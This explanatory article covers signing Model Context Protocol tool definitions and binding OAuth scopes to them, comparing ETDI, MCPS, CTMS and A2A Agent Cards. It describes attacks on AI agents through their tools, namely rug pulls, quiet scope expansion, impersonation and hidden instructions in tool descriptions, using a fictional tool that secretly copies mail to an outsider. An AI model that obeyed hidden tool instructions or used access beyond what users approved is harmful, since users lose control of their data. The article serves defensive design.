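# Signed permission declarations and OAuth scope binding for AI agent tools

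## How an approved tool can gain access unnoticed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions in other software that do things like read a calendar, query a database or send a message. The user usually approves a tool before its first use, based on what it does at that time. The provider, the person or company that publishes the tool, can change it afterwards. One proposed safeguard is a signed permission declaration, in which the provider lists the kinds of access the tool needs, using labels from the authorization standard OAuth, and signs the list together with the rest of the tool's description. If the list later grows, the agent's software can detect the change and ask the user to approve the tool again.

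Most of the work on this idea concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which agent software discovers and calls tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes it as the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools. The post announcing the protocol's July 2026 revision reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

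### How a host application finds and calls a tool

The program that the user runs, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor, is the host application. It brings together the model and a set of MCP clients, one for each tool server it connects to. A tool server is a separate program that offers one or more tools. Some servers run on the user's own machine. Others run remotely, and a remote server typically serves many clients at once. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* walks through the exchange, which in outline goes like this:

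1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a tool definition for each tool: its name, a description, the format of its inputs and some other metadata.
2. The host application merges the definitions from all its servers into one registry and passes them to the model.
3. The user asks for something. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, going by the description and the input format.
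4. The host application may ask the user to confirm.
5. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the arguments.
6. The server runs its code and returns a result, which the host application adds to the model's context.

In descriptions of the protocol from 2025, the client and server begin with a handshake. The July 2026 revision removed it, so each request now carries the protocol version and client information. The revision also lets a client keep a tool list for a period the server suggests, which is five minutes in the overview's example.

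The specification in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the set of tools a server offers to change over time. A client can subscribe to notices of such changes, but a notice shows only that the list has changed, so the client has to fetch the list again to see how. Because delivery of these notices is not guaranteed, the overview advises clients to poll as well.

The client and the model receive a tool's definition, not the server's code. The description is the most important part of the definition for the model, which uses it to decide when to call the tool and what to pass to it. tianpan.co's *Your Tool Descriptions Are an Instruction Channel the Model Obeys* (2026) argues that security reviewers read a tool's code but almost never its description. A provider can therefore change the agent's behaviour by rewriting the description, without changing any program on the user's machine.

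Standard tool definitions contain little to check. The documentation of GenMCP, a software library for MCP, lists every field the official July 2026 schema defines for a tool: name, title, description, icons, input schema, output schema, annotations, and `_meta`, a slot for extra data. There is no field for a version number, a provider's identity, a hash, a signature, or the scopes the tool needs. A server can report its own name and version, but only for debugging and compatibility, and server names may not be unique, according to the specification.

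The annotations resemble a permission list, with hints that a tool only reads or that its changes are destructive. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) explained that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, so clients must treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. A provider could put a signature in `_meta`, but off-the-shelf clients will not read keys they don't support, according to the same post.

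An encrypted web connection to a remote server shows the client which internet domain it has reached, but it doesn't prove that the provider wrote the tool definition or that the definition matches the one the user approved earlier.

### Scopes and access tokens

OAuth addresses a different problem, which is how a person can let one program use data held by another without giving it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her photographs from a photo-sharing site. She signs in at a server the photo-sharing site trusts and approves the request, and that server issues the printing service its own credential.

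In the standard's terms, the woman is the resource owner, the printing service is the client, and the photo-sharing site, which holds the data, is the resource server. The authorization server asks for her consent and issues an access token, a string that stands for particular kinds of access for a limited time. A scope is a text label for one such kind of access. For example, a token with the scope `mail.read` lets its holder read mail, but a request to send mail with that token should fail. The client only presents the token, and the two servers enforce its limits.

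In MCP, the client inside the host application is the OAuth client, and the tool server is the resource server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes a sequence that starts when the client sends a request without a token. The tool server rejects the request and points the client to a document that names the authorization server. The client opens the authorization server's page in a browser, where the user signs in and consents. The client then receives an access token and attaches it to every request. The tool server must check that the authorization server issued the token only for that tool server.

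Authorization is optional in MCP, and a server that runs on the user's machine and communicates directly with the client is supposed to take its credentials from its environment, so some tools involve no OAuth consent. Many tools also connect to other services. For example, a server that summarises mail must fetch it from a mail service, but it is not allowed to forward the client's token to do so. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) explains that the server has to obtain a separate credential. The scopes on the client's token govern what the client may ask of the tool server, but the server's access to the user's mailbox depends on that separate credential.

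Dissanayaka also observes that OAuth captures consent once, when the user grants access, and that the agent may still be acting on that consent hundreds of calls later. A user of an MCP tool has often approved the tool in the host application and separately allowed a set of scopes at the authorization server. The standard tool definition does not connect these two decisions, since it has nowhere to list scopes.

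### What a hash and a signature prove

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, called a hash or message digest. The same input always produces the same hash. With a sound function, even a one-character change produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same hash. A client that stores the hash of a tool definition can therefore check later whether it has received exactly the same definition. The hash doesn't show who made a change, because anyone who replaces the definition can compute a hash for the new one.

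Digital signatures link data to a person or company. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out a scheme for US federal agencies in which each signer holds a secret private key and a matching public key. The signer typically hashes the data and combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature, which anyone with the public key can verify. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has modified it since.

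Both assurances hold only if the signer keeps the private key secret and the verifier has the right public key. Neither means that the signed text is true. If a provider signs a definition that describes a tool as harmless, the signature will verify even if the tool is harmful.

### An approval that rests on a name

MCP identifies a tool mainly by its name. The architecture overview calls the name the "primary key" for running a tool, and a call goes through as long as the name matches one in the server's list. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) argue in *ETDI* that approvals tend to depend on the name too. They say a typical client may ask for permission when it first encounters a tool with a given name or identifier, but does not fetch and re-check the full definition before each later use. With such a client, a provider who keeps the tool's name can change everything else about the tool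 without losing the approval.

This account describes clients of early 2025 in general terms and is not based on a survey. Practice varies, and the specification now recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. Still, the MCP project's March 2026 post reports that most clients treat installation as the signal of trust and draw no further distinctions.

Asking the user to confirm each call offers limited protection, because the prompt can show the tool's name and the outgoing arguments but not what the server does with them. If a user asks for a summary of Tuesday's budget meeting, the arguments look the same even after the server changes how it uses them.

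*Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI)*, a design document on the same proposal, includes a diagram in which a user approves a weather tool for location data only and the server later returns a modified definition. A note beside the client reads "No way to detect the change". This is too strong, because a host application that kept a copy or a hash of the approved definition could already compare it with the new one. However, standard MCP has no built-in means of making that comparison, nor any way to tell the provider's own update from someone else's tampering.

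### Three ways the Meeting Summariser's access can grow

Meeting Summariser 1.0 is a fictional tool that takes the name of a meeting from the user, reads the calendar entry and related mail, and returns a page of notes. It runs on its provider's server, and the user has approved it for two scopes, `calendar.read` and `mail.read`. For simplicity, the example assumes that these same two scopes apply to both the token the host application presents to the tool server and the credential the tool server uses to reach the calendar and mailbox. It also assumes that the tool's definition has an added field for scopes, since standard MCP has none.

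The declared scopes (D) are those listed in the tool's definition, the approved scopes (A) are those the user accepted, the granted scopes (G) are those the token carries, and the required scopes (R) are those a particular call needs. On the day of approval, all four sets consist of `calendar.read` and `mail.read`. After that, the tool's access or its use of the data can grow in three ways.

| | Declared scopes (D) | Required scopes (R) | Where the change first appears |
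|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | `mail.send` added | `mail.send` added when the tool sends mail | In the new definition |
| Case 2 | Unchanged | `mail.send` added | In the server's reply to a call |
| Case 3 | Unchanged | Unchanged | In the server's own code and traffic |

**Case 1: a new definition lists `mail.send`.** The provider publishes version 1.1, which can mail the finished notes to everyone who attended. This may be harmless, and many users would want it, but they approved a tool that only reads, and the new version can also send mail in their name. D now includes a scope that A lacks. The old token still carries only the two reading scopes, so the new declaration alone doesn't give the tool more access. The danger comes when a host application finds "Meeting Summariser" among its approved tools and requests a token for every scope on the new list without asking the user again. In plain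 MCP, without the scope field, the client might see only a reworded description or a new `recipients` parameter, or no difference at all.

**Case 2: the definition stays the same, but the server asks for `mail.send` during a call.** The user requests a summary as usual. The server refuses the call and returns a scope challenge, which names `mail.send` as a scope the client must obtain first. If the client complies, R grows beyond both D and A, and G does too once the authorization server issues the wider token. Comparing definitions doesn't reveal this, because the definition is identical to the approved one. The authorization server may still show the user a consent screen, but if it issues the token without one, the tool gains access without anyone deciding to allow it.

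**In case 3, the definition and the scopes stay the same, but new code sends the mail to an outsider.** The provider, or an intruder who has taken over the server, installs a different program behind the same name. The new program still reads the calendar entry and the mail and returns good notes, but it also copies the messages to an outside address over the server's own internet connection. This doesn't require `mail.send` because nothing is sent from the user's mail account. All four sets of scopes still match. `mail.read` allowed the server to obtain the messages, and OAuth does not control what the server does with them afterward.

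Cases 1 and 2 can lead to quiet scope expansion, in which a tool's permitted access grows without a new decision by the user or an administrator. In case 3, the permitted access stays the same and only the use of the data changes. A "rug pull" in the literature is a harmful change to a tool after its approval. Case 3 is always a rug pull, while cases 1 and 2 are rug pulls only if the provider intends harm or the change causes it. A defence that treated every honest update as an attack would soon frustrate its users.

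### The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface

The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) is a proposed extension to MCP that combines signed tool definitions with OAuth scopes. Bhatt and colleagues, who work in security and two of whom have ties to the software-security organisation OWASP, published it in June 2025. ETDI is meant to prevent rug pulls and stop tools from impersonating other tools. The provider signs each definition, and the client verifies the signature before showing the tool to the user or the model. Any change to the definition requires a new version with a new signature, which the client asks the user to approve. The signed text includes the permissions the tool needs, for instance as OAuth scopes, so a provider cannot add permissions without changing the approved definition. The paper also describes a version in which an OAuth identity provider vouches for the tool,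 and a further layer of rules that software checks at each call.

ETDI assumes that the user and host application are trustworthy but the tool may not be, much as a phone's operating system doesn't automatically trust the apps installed on it. Bhatt and colleagues provide pseudo-code and link to a prototype built on MCP's Python SDK. They argue that ETDI is secure based on its design, but the paper reports no tests against real attacks or with users. The tool schema in the July 2026 revision of MCP includes none of ETDI's additions, so a provider who wants to use them today needs clients that specifically support them.

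The paper's own example of a rug pull is hard for its proposal to catch. A user approves "Daily Wallpaper" 1.0 to access the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks later, its provider changes the code on the server so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial keywords and uploads what it finds, but keeps the same version number to avoid a new approval. If the provider also leaves the rest of the definition unchanged, the old signature remains valid. ETDI allows a definition to include a hash of the server's published interface, which would expose some changes to the server's code, but that code can change a great deal without altering the interface. The wallpaper tool is closer to case 3 than to case 1, where a signed list of scopes is most useful.

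"Tool poisoning" refers to two different attacks in this literature. Bhatt and colleagues use the term for impersonation, termed "tool squatting" in their paper's title. In their example, an attacker copies the name, description and claimed publisher of a trusted document scanner, and the user or the model picks the copy. Many other sources, including the guide *MCP Security Best Practices*, use the term for malicious instructions hidden in a tool's metadata, where the model will read them and the user probably will not. Signatures work against impersonation because the impostor lacks the real provider's private key, but they do not remove hidden instructions that the real provider wrote and signed.

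## What a signed permission declaration contains and who vouches for it

Bhatt and colleagues describe the fields of a signed permission declaration but don't specify a file format, so the example below shows one possible format. It is a declaration for the Meeting Summariser, whose provider owns the domain `notes.example`.

```json
{
  "id": "notes.example/meeting-summariser",
  "provider": "notes.example",
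  "server": "https://tools.notes.example",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "name": "Meeting Summariser",
  "description": "Reads a meeting's calendar entry and related mail and returns a page of notes.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "meeting": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["meeting"]
  },
  "scopes": ["calendar.read", "mail.read"],
  "callerEntitlements": {
    "issuer": "https://login.notes.example",
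    "plan": "team"
  }
}
```

The model needs the description and the input schema, as with any MCP tool. The `id` stays the same across versions, so the client can recognise version 1.1.0 as an update to a tool the user already has. The client uses `provider` to find the right public key. The `scopes` field holds the declared scopes (D).

The `callerEntitlements` field instead lists what the user or host application must already have before the tool will serve them. In this example, that is a paid team plan, which the provider's sign-in service can confirm. Bhatt and colleagues want providers to declare such conditions next to the permissions, including which authorization server's tokens the tool accepts and which scopes those tokens must carry. Because entitlements can also name scopes, a client that showed the user only the `scopes` list would omit a `mail.send` scope that the provider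 had put under entitlements.

The meaning of a scope label depends on the authorization server. `mail.read` might cover whole messages at one mail service and only subject lines at another, and either service could redefine it later. The signature protects the label from alteration but doesn't guarantee what the label means.

### Encoding, hashing and signing

JSON, the text format that MCP uses, allows many ways of writing the same data. Software treats the two lines below as equal, because the order of the fields and the spaces between them have no meaning:

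```json
{"version": "1.0.0", "scopes": ["calendar.read", "mail.read"]}
{"scopes":["calendar.read","mail.read"],"version":"1.0.0"}
```

A hash function works on the characters of the JSON text, so two copies of a declaration with their fields in different orders would produce unrelated hashes. Servers typically rebuild the JSON for each request, so a routine software update could reorder the fields. A client that hashed the text exactly as it arrived would then reject the signature, even though the declaration's content was the same.

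Canonical encoding solves this by having the signer and the verifier both convert the data to one agreed form before hashing it. Several of the designs below use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785), which sorts the field names, removes the spaces and allows only one way of writing each number and character. The second line above is already in this form. Numbers often cause trouble. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal to add signatures to MCP, points out that JavaScript writes the number 1.0 as `1` while Python keeps `1.0`.

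The scheme does not sort lists, because their order often matters. If the provider later wrote `mail.read` before `calendar.read`, the same permissions would produce a different hash, so the signing software should sort the scopes itself.

Signing and verification then go as follows:

1. The provider's signing software collects the fields that the signature will cover.
2. It converts them to canonical form and computes a hash, usually with a function called SHA-256.
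3. It combines the hash with the provider's private key to produce the signature.
4. The provider publishes the declaration together with the signature and an identifier for the key.
5. The client collects the same fields from what it receives and computes the canonical form and the hash for itself.
6. The client checks the signature against this hash and the provider's public key. If the check fails, either someone has altered the declaration or a different key signed it.

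If the signature is invalid or missing, an ETDI client can hide the tool, display a warning or refuse to call it. It needs such a rule for missing signatures because an attacker who can't forge a signature can still delete one. A client that accepts unsigned tools would detect the deletion only if it had a record that the tool was previously signed.

Step 5 is easy to get wrong. In Sharif's draft, the server sends a hash with the signed definition, and the client compares it with the hash it stored earlier. The listed verification steps do not tell the client to recompute the hash. A provider could sign a new description, attach the old hash, and pass both checks in a client that followed the steps literally. Computing the hash locally prevents this and takes very little computation.

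Anyone can also download the Meeting Summariser's signed declaration and republish it unchanged from their own server. The signature will still verify because the text is the same. For this reason the example includes the `server` field, which Bhatt and colleagues don't list among the contents of a signed definition. Sharif's draft has an equivalent called `author_origin`, the web address of the tool's author, which clients should compare with the address of the server offering the tool. `author_origin` is optional so that authors can let other people's servers host their tools, but without it the client doesn't make this comparison.

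### When the scope list lies outside the signature

Suppose the provider signs every field except `scopes`, and an intruder gains control of the tool server and adds `mail.send` to the list. The signature still verifies, so the client shows the user that `notes.example` has signed this tool, alongside three scopes that include the `mail.send` the provider never requested. The user is probably more likely to approve the altered list than if the client had shown no signature.

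With `scopes` inside the signed part, the same edit changes the hash and the check fails. The intruder would need the provider's private key to produce a new signature. This protects the definition only if the key is kept off the server, for example by signing each release on a separate machine. If the server signs definitions as it sends them, whoever breaks in gets the key, or at least the ability to sign with it.

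The signature should also cover the version number, because an intruder could otherwise relabel an old declaration as the latest one. The intruder could still bring back version 1.0.0 with its valid signature, so the client has to check whether it has already received a newer version.

### What four designs sign

Of the designs that apply to MCP tools, only ETDI includes permissions in the signed tool definition. The definition also contains the tool's name, description, input and output formats, and version, and it lists the permissions the tool needs in detail.

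MCPS, short for MCP Secure, covers much less. Sharif's abstract describes signatures over "the full tool object", but the signing procedure in the August 2026 version signs only the name, description, input schema and author's web address. It leaves out the version, output schema and annotations, and has no field for scopes. A provider could list scopes in `_meta`, MCP's slot for extra data, but the tool signature would not protect them.

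MCPS also has the server sign every message it sends, including the one that carries the tool list. That signature would cover a scope list in `_meta`, so the client could detect any change made in transit. But an intruder who controls the server can change the list and sign the message again with the server's key.

The Canonical Tool Manifest Specification (CTMS) is a separate scheme with a public Python implementation. *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, the post that introduces it, lists seven signed fields: name, title, description, input schema, output schema, annotations and execution constraints. It also says that when a schema refers to definitions stored elsewhere, the signing software copies them into the schema before hashing it, so that the signed form is complete in itself.

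CTMS has no field for scopes either, and its signature doesn't cover `_meta`. A provider could write the scopes into the description, which the signature covers in both MCPS and CTMS. The client would then detect any change to the description, but without an agreed format it could not reliably extract the scopes and compare them.

In the CTMS post's demonstration, the software passes one unaltered tool and blocks four altered ones. The alterations are hidden instructions in the description, a slight rewording, an extra input field that collects the user's recent messages, and the removal of the hint that a tool only reads data. Any sound hash function would give this result, so the demonstration shows that the code works but not how often the scheme would stop attacks in use.

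Agent2Agent (A2A), a neighbouring protocol that lets agents find each other and hand over work, does have signed scope lists. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a JSON file with its address, skills and sign-in requirements. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 0.3 added a field for signatures and version 1.0 specified the signing method, which uses the same canonical encoding as MCPS and CTMS. A Google Cloud reference page and the Lossless Group's notes on version 1.0 both show security schemes, security requirements and signatures as fields of one card. The sample card in Tyk's *A2A protocol* is for a travel agent that requires the OAuth scopes `flights:read` and `flights:write`.

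A signed Agent Card can therefore protect a list of the OAuth scopes that a caller must hold to use the agent. This list is closer to `callerEntitlements` than to a list of what the agent itself can access. For example, the travel agent may have access to a company's payment system through credentials that its card doesn't list. A card also describes a whole agent, whereas an MCP definition describes one tool.

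| Design | What the provider's signature covers | OAuth scopes covered? | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETDI | The whole definition, with version and permissions | Yes | Research proposal with a prototype |
| MCPS | Name, description, input schema, author's address | No | Individual Internet-Draft |
| CTMS | Seven fields of the MCP tool definition | No | Independent specification, version 1.0 |
| A2A Agent Card | The card of a whole agent | Yes, those a caller must hold | Optional feature of a published protocol |

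None of the three MCP designs is part of MCP. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that published the OAuth standard. The IETF's records list the first version of Sharif's draft as an individual submission that no IETF group has taken up. The "Standards Track" label on its front page shows the status Sharif intends for it. The August version expires in February 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

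The draft is also partly out of date, because its client and server agree on security settings during MCP's opening handshake, which the July 2026 revision of the protocol removed. CTMS is out of date too, though less so, since one of its seven fields, `execution`, no longer appears in the official tool schema. The post on CTMS includes an open request for client developers to adopt it and for a second implementation in another programming language.

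### Whose key the client trusts

Anyone can generate a key pair and sign a declaration that names `notes.example` as the provider, and the signature will verify against the public key that comes with it. A valid signature is therefore useful only if the client has a reason to believe that the key belongs to `notes.example`. The designs provide different reasons.

The simplest method is for the client to store the key it sees on first contact and check for the same key afterwards. This requires no outside organisation and exposes an impostor who appears later, but it fails if the impostor makes contact first. In MCPS, the client instead stores the hash of the tool definition on first contact. The hash shows only that the definition has changed, whereas a stored key lets the client tell that an update comes from the same signer.

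Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the maker of the host application could ship the providers' public keys with it, or that the client could fetch them from a trusted registry. Either way, whoever supplies the keys can check providers before admitting them. This also gives the supplier a lot of power, because whoever runs the registry, or breaks into it, can replace one provider's key with another.

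A certificate chain spreads this work over several organisations. MCPS uses a signed credential, the Agent Passport, which ties a public key to a name and a web address. A Trust Authority issues and signs the passport, and another authority may have vouched for the first. The client follows these signatures upward, through at most five intermediate authorities, until it reaches one whose key is already on its list. Any organisation can set up a Trust Authority, so the client must treat a passport from an unknown authority as if it had no backing.

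Sharif's draft grades the result on five levels, L0 to L4. Self-signed passports always count as L0. L3 requires the authority to confirm that the holder controls the web address, for instance by asking them to place a code on the site. It is also the first level at which tools must be signed. L4 adds a security audit and live checks for withdrawn passports. Even a high level is better evidence of who signed a tool than of what the tool does.

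In CTMS, the provider signs in with an existing account from a company such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore, a signing service for software, then issues a short-lived certificate that links the signature to that account, so the provider has no long-lived key to look after. The client can require a particular publisher, such as `publisher@example.com`. This check is optional in the CTMS command-line tool, and verification without it seems to show only that somebody with an account signed the definition.

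The tool checks even less in offline mode, where it compares the definition with the signed manifest but doesn't verify the signature. An attacker who supplies a matching definition and manifest would therefore pass. Offline mode is safe only with a manifest that the client has already verified and stored.

In ETDI's OAuth version, the identity provider issues an attestation token for the tool.

Sigstore records each signature in a public, append-only log. The log can't prevent a false signature, but the provider of the Meeting Summariser can search it and discover that somebody signed a version 1.1.0 in the provider's name. This helps only if someone checks the log, and the client may have accepted the false version hours earlier.

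*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that A2A cards may be signed and that clients should check any signatures they find, but the operator still has to decide which signers to accept, where to get their keys and how to handle revoked keys. Two companies could therefore both follow the A2A specification while one accepts a card that the other rejects.

### Stolen keys, new owners and revocation

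A thief who copies the Meeting Summariser's private key can sign a version 1.1.0 declaration that lists `mail.send`. To get it to users, the thief must also break into the tool server, or put a different address in the signed `server` field and lure users there. The signature will pass every client's check. A client that compares the new declaration with the approved one will still detect the extra scope and ask the user to approve it, but the request will appear to come from the real provider.

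Once the provider discovers the theft, it needs a way to tell clients to stop trusting the key. In MCPS, a Trust Authority that issues L4 passports must publish either a signed list of withdrawn passports or a page where clients can check one passport at a time. By default, clients refresh the list every five minutes. If an L4 client can't reach the authority and has no recent answer stored, it must reject the passport. This is the safe choice, but an outage at the authority can then disable legitimate tools.

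Below L4, clients skip these checks unless an operator turns them on. At L3, the first level that requires signatures on tools, a stolen key can therefore keep working until the passport expires. In the draft's worked example, the client's passport is valid for six months.

To replace a stolen key, the provider generates a new key pair and asks the authority for a new passport, including a hash of the old public key in the request. Sharif says this hash lets the authority verify the request. However, anyone who has seen the old passport can compute the hash, including the thief, so the authority needs other evidence of who is asking. It could check again that the applicant controls the web address, but this would not help if the thief has also taken over the server.

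Withdrawing the old passport also affects the declarations that the provider signed honestly before the theft. An MCPS tool signature comes with a date, but the signature does not cover that date, so the thief can backdate a new signature. The client cannot reliably tell old signatures from forged ones, so the provider has to sign everything again. An entry in a public log gives independent evidence of when somebody signed. CTMS has no lasting key to steal, so the thief would have to take over the provider's Google or GitHub account instead.

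Routine replacement is easier, because the provider still controls the old key. MCPS recommends a period in which clients accept both passports, so that the provider can move its servers over gradually. The authority withdraws the old passport once the new one is in use. After a theft, this overlap would give the thief extra time. A client that only remembers a key from first contact can't tell a planned replacement from an impostor's key, so the provider can sign the new key with the old one to show that the change is genuine. Bhatt and colleagues call secure key management "paramount" but don't give a procedure for replacing or withdrawing the keys that providers use to sign definitions directly.

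Suppose the provider sells the Meeting Summariser to another company. If the seller hands over the private key with the code, the new owner's signatures are valid, so clients can't detect the sale, and users who trusted the old company are now trusting a company they don't know. If the buyer uses its own key, the signer is unfamiliar to clients, and they can't distinguish an honest sale from a hijacking.

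A link to a web address or an account doesn't show whether ownership has changed, since the buyer may acquire those too. MCPS has no rule for a change of ownership. A cautious client could ask for approval again whenever the signing identity changes, and the sale contract could require the buyer to use a new identity, but the client can't enforce that contract.

### Measurements from a system that signs each request

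Bhatt and colleagues give no measurements for their ETDI prototype, but they expect token checks to add some delay and calls to a remote policy engine to add more. The available figures are for a related system with a different design, which Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026) built to sign individual tool requests and describe in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*.

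In this system, the model's request to use a tool becomes a manifest with three parts: the details the user can see, data about the tool, such as its identifier and the scope requested, and a timestamp. Software run by the operator checks the manifest against a set of rules. If it passes every rule, the software converts it to canonical form, hashes it and signs it with a key kept in protected hardware. A verifier checks the signature before the tool runs, and the system adds the accepted request to a log that makes later alterations detectable.

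The signature here shows that the operator's rules allowed this one request, but not who wrote the tool or whether the tool's definition has changed since the user approved it. A system could use both kinds of signature, with the provider signing the list of scopes and the operator signing each request that stays within it.

Jamshidi and colleagues tested the system with three language models and batches of 100 to 50,000 manifests. They also set up four scenarios with deliberate attacks:

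| Scenario | Attack | Rejected | Mean verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Replay of an expired request | 99.2% | 3.8 ms |
| Finance | Request for a wider scope than allowed | 98.7% | 4.1 ms |
| Document retrieval | Altered tool identifier and metadata | 99.4% | 4.5 ms |
| Several agents | Hidden changes to metadata | 98.9% | 4.8 ms |

The attack on scopes had the lowest rejection rate, which is odd because comparing a requested scope with a list of allowed ones is a yes-or-no check that should catch every case. The paper doesn't explain the 1.3% that got through.

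The researchers found that removing parts of the system weakened it. The full system accepted 0.8% of invalid manifests, compared with 18.7% without signatures and 6.7% without canonical encoding. Removing the timestamp check cut the detection of replayed requests from 99.1% to 22.8%.

Throughput fell by less than 5%, and verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices at the edge of a network. A provider's signature on a definition should add less overhead overall, since the client needs to check it only when it receives the definition, not at every call.

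Reliability was a bigger problem, with only about 80% of verifications succeeding regardless of batch size. Jamshidi and colleagues trace many of the failures to delays in verifiers learning that a key had been withdrawn. One of the two signing keys accounted for more than 7,400 such failures in the largest batch. This fits the concern about revocation in MCPS, where withdrawing a key is simple in principle but every verifier has to learn of it promptly.

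There is reason to be cautious about these numbers, because the researchers generated the workloads artificially and built the four scenarios themselves. The paper also has unfilled placeholders where the signature scheme, the number of runs and the model settings should be, so nobody could repeat the experiment from the paper alone. The finding that signing adds only milliseconds is plausible on general grounds, but the rejection rates are harder to rely on.

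### What Windows requires of MCP servers

An operating system vendor can impose rules that a protocol leaves optional. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (May 2025) set out five conditions for including a server in Windows 11's registry of MCP servers. Developers would have to sign the server's code, give its package a verified identity, declare the privileges it needs, submit its interfaces to security testing, and keep its tool definitions fixed while it runs. Microsoft added that the conditions might change.

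That plan comes close to a signed permission declaration that Windows checks. In November, Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced a public preview of MCP support and of the registry. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025), from the same day, listed the signing of agents by trusted sources, with revocable signatures, among its security principles, but did not mention servers.

The rules in the preview documentation are narrower than the plan. By default, servers run in a separate Windows session under their own user account. To run this way, a server needs a package identity and must register through MSIX, a Windows package format that normally requires a signature. It also needs a manifest that lists its tools in advance. Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle* says this list must exactly match what the server returns when it runs, and the server must not change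 its tools, their descriptions or their schemas while running. A developer who changes a tool must also update the manifest, or the server can no longer run in the default mode.

If the Meeting Summariser were a local Windows program, the provider could not quietly add a `recipients` field to its input schema. But the privileges that a server declares cover folders on the user's computer, not OAuth scopes, so a request for `mail.send` at a remote mail service would not appear among them. A server in the separate session can also use the internet freely, so case 3 remains possible.

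Even for folders, the preview grants permission more broadly than the declaration suggests. When a server declares that it needs the user's files, Windows prompts the user for permission but grants it to the whole host application. Microsoft warns that every MCP server used by that host can then access the same files, including servers that did not declare a need for them. The May 2025 plan was to require separate approval for each pair of client and tool.

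By mid-2026, Microsoft still labelled the registry a prerelease product that might change substantially. Researchers at Origin who reverse-engineered the registry software report that Microsoft has left client checks and consent handling largely undocumented. According to Millward (2026) in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, Microsoft made its execution containers for agents generally available in October 2026. These containers limit what an agent can do on the machine, regardless of what a tool's provider has declared.

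## Detecting a changed definition

A client can detect that version 1.1.0 of the Meeting Summariser requests more permissions than version 1.0.0 only if it has a record of what the user approved. The usual method is pinning, in which the client stores a hash of the approved definition and compares the hashes of later definitions with it. ETDI combines pinning with the signature check. Its client also stores the approved permissions, so it can distinguish an added scope from a corrected typo.

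### ETDI's checks, branch by branch

Bhatt and colleagues give the procedure in pseudo-code, which the client runs when it first encounters a tool or receives an update. The client verifies the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the definition if the check fails. It then looks up the tool's identifier in its own records:

| What the client finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| No earlier approval | Asks the user to approve a new tool |
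| Same version, same hash | Accepts the definition without asking |
| Same version, different hash | Logs tampering and asks the user to approve the tool again |
| Older version than the approved one | Logs a warning, and a policy decides whether to allow, warn or block |
| Newer version | Asks the user to approve the new version |

If the user refuses, the client rejects the definition. If the definition passes, the client stores the tool's identifier, version, content hash and permissions, replacing the earlier record. In case 1, version 1.1.0 has a valid signature and a higher number, so the client asks the user to approve it. The client would ask even if the provider had only reworded the description.

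These checks depend on the client fetching the definition again, but MCP lets it reuse a tool list for a period the server suggests. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), the server may change its tools before that period ends. A client that receives a change notice should discard its copy at once, but one that gets no notice can keep using an outdated definition until the copy expires. In case 1 the delay does little harm, because a client that has not yet seen `mail.send` on the list has no reason to request it.

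### Why a valid signature is not enough

A dishonest provider holds the real private key, so it can add `mail.send` to the definition of version 1.0.0, keep the version number and sign the result. The new signature is valid because it covers the new text, so a client that checks only signatures and version numbers would miss the change. A client can detect it by comparing the new definition's hash with the stored hash.

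The diagram of this attack in *Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI)* shows the signature check failing, which would happen only if the person making the change lacked the provider's key. The accompanying text adds the missing step, in which the client compares the definition's signature or hash with the stored one. Comparing hashes is better because comparing signatures can raise false alarms. Software using ECDSA, one of the signature schemes Bhatt and colleagues suggest, normally picks a new random number for each signature, so signing an unchanged definition twice produces two different signatures.

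Bhatt and colleagues call versions immutable, but their pseudo-code allows the content to change under the same version number. The client offers the changed definition to the user and, if the user agrees, stores the new hash with the old version number. The project's documentation page *ETDI Rug Poisoning Protection* describes the same behaviour. The client revokes the approval when the hash changes, whatever the version number, and someone must approve the tool again.

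After such an approval, "1.0.0" refers to two different definitions. An administrator who reads in a log that a colleague approved 1.0.0 can't tell which one the colleague saw. The prompt is also odd because the client has just logged tampering and now prompts the user to accept or reject it. Rejecting the definition until the provider publishes it as 1.0.1 would fit the principle better. This would inconvenience an honest provider who fixed a typo without changing the version number, but the provider could easily resolve it by changing the number.

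### Finding the added scopes

A prompt that asks only whether to approve version 1.1.0 doesn't tell the user what has changed. The client can work this out from the permissions it stored. Let D_new be the set of scopes in the new definition and A the set the user has approved. If D_new ⊆ A, every scope on the new list already has the user's approval and the provider has added nothing. Otherwise the client must show the user D_new \ A, the scopes that are on the new list but not among the approved ones. For version 1.1.0:

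```text
A         = {calendar.read, mail.read}
D_new     = {calendar.read, mail.read, mail.send}
D_new \ A = {mail.send}
```

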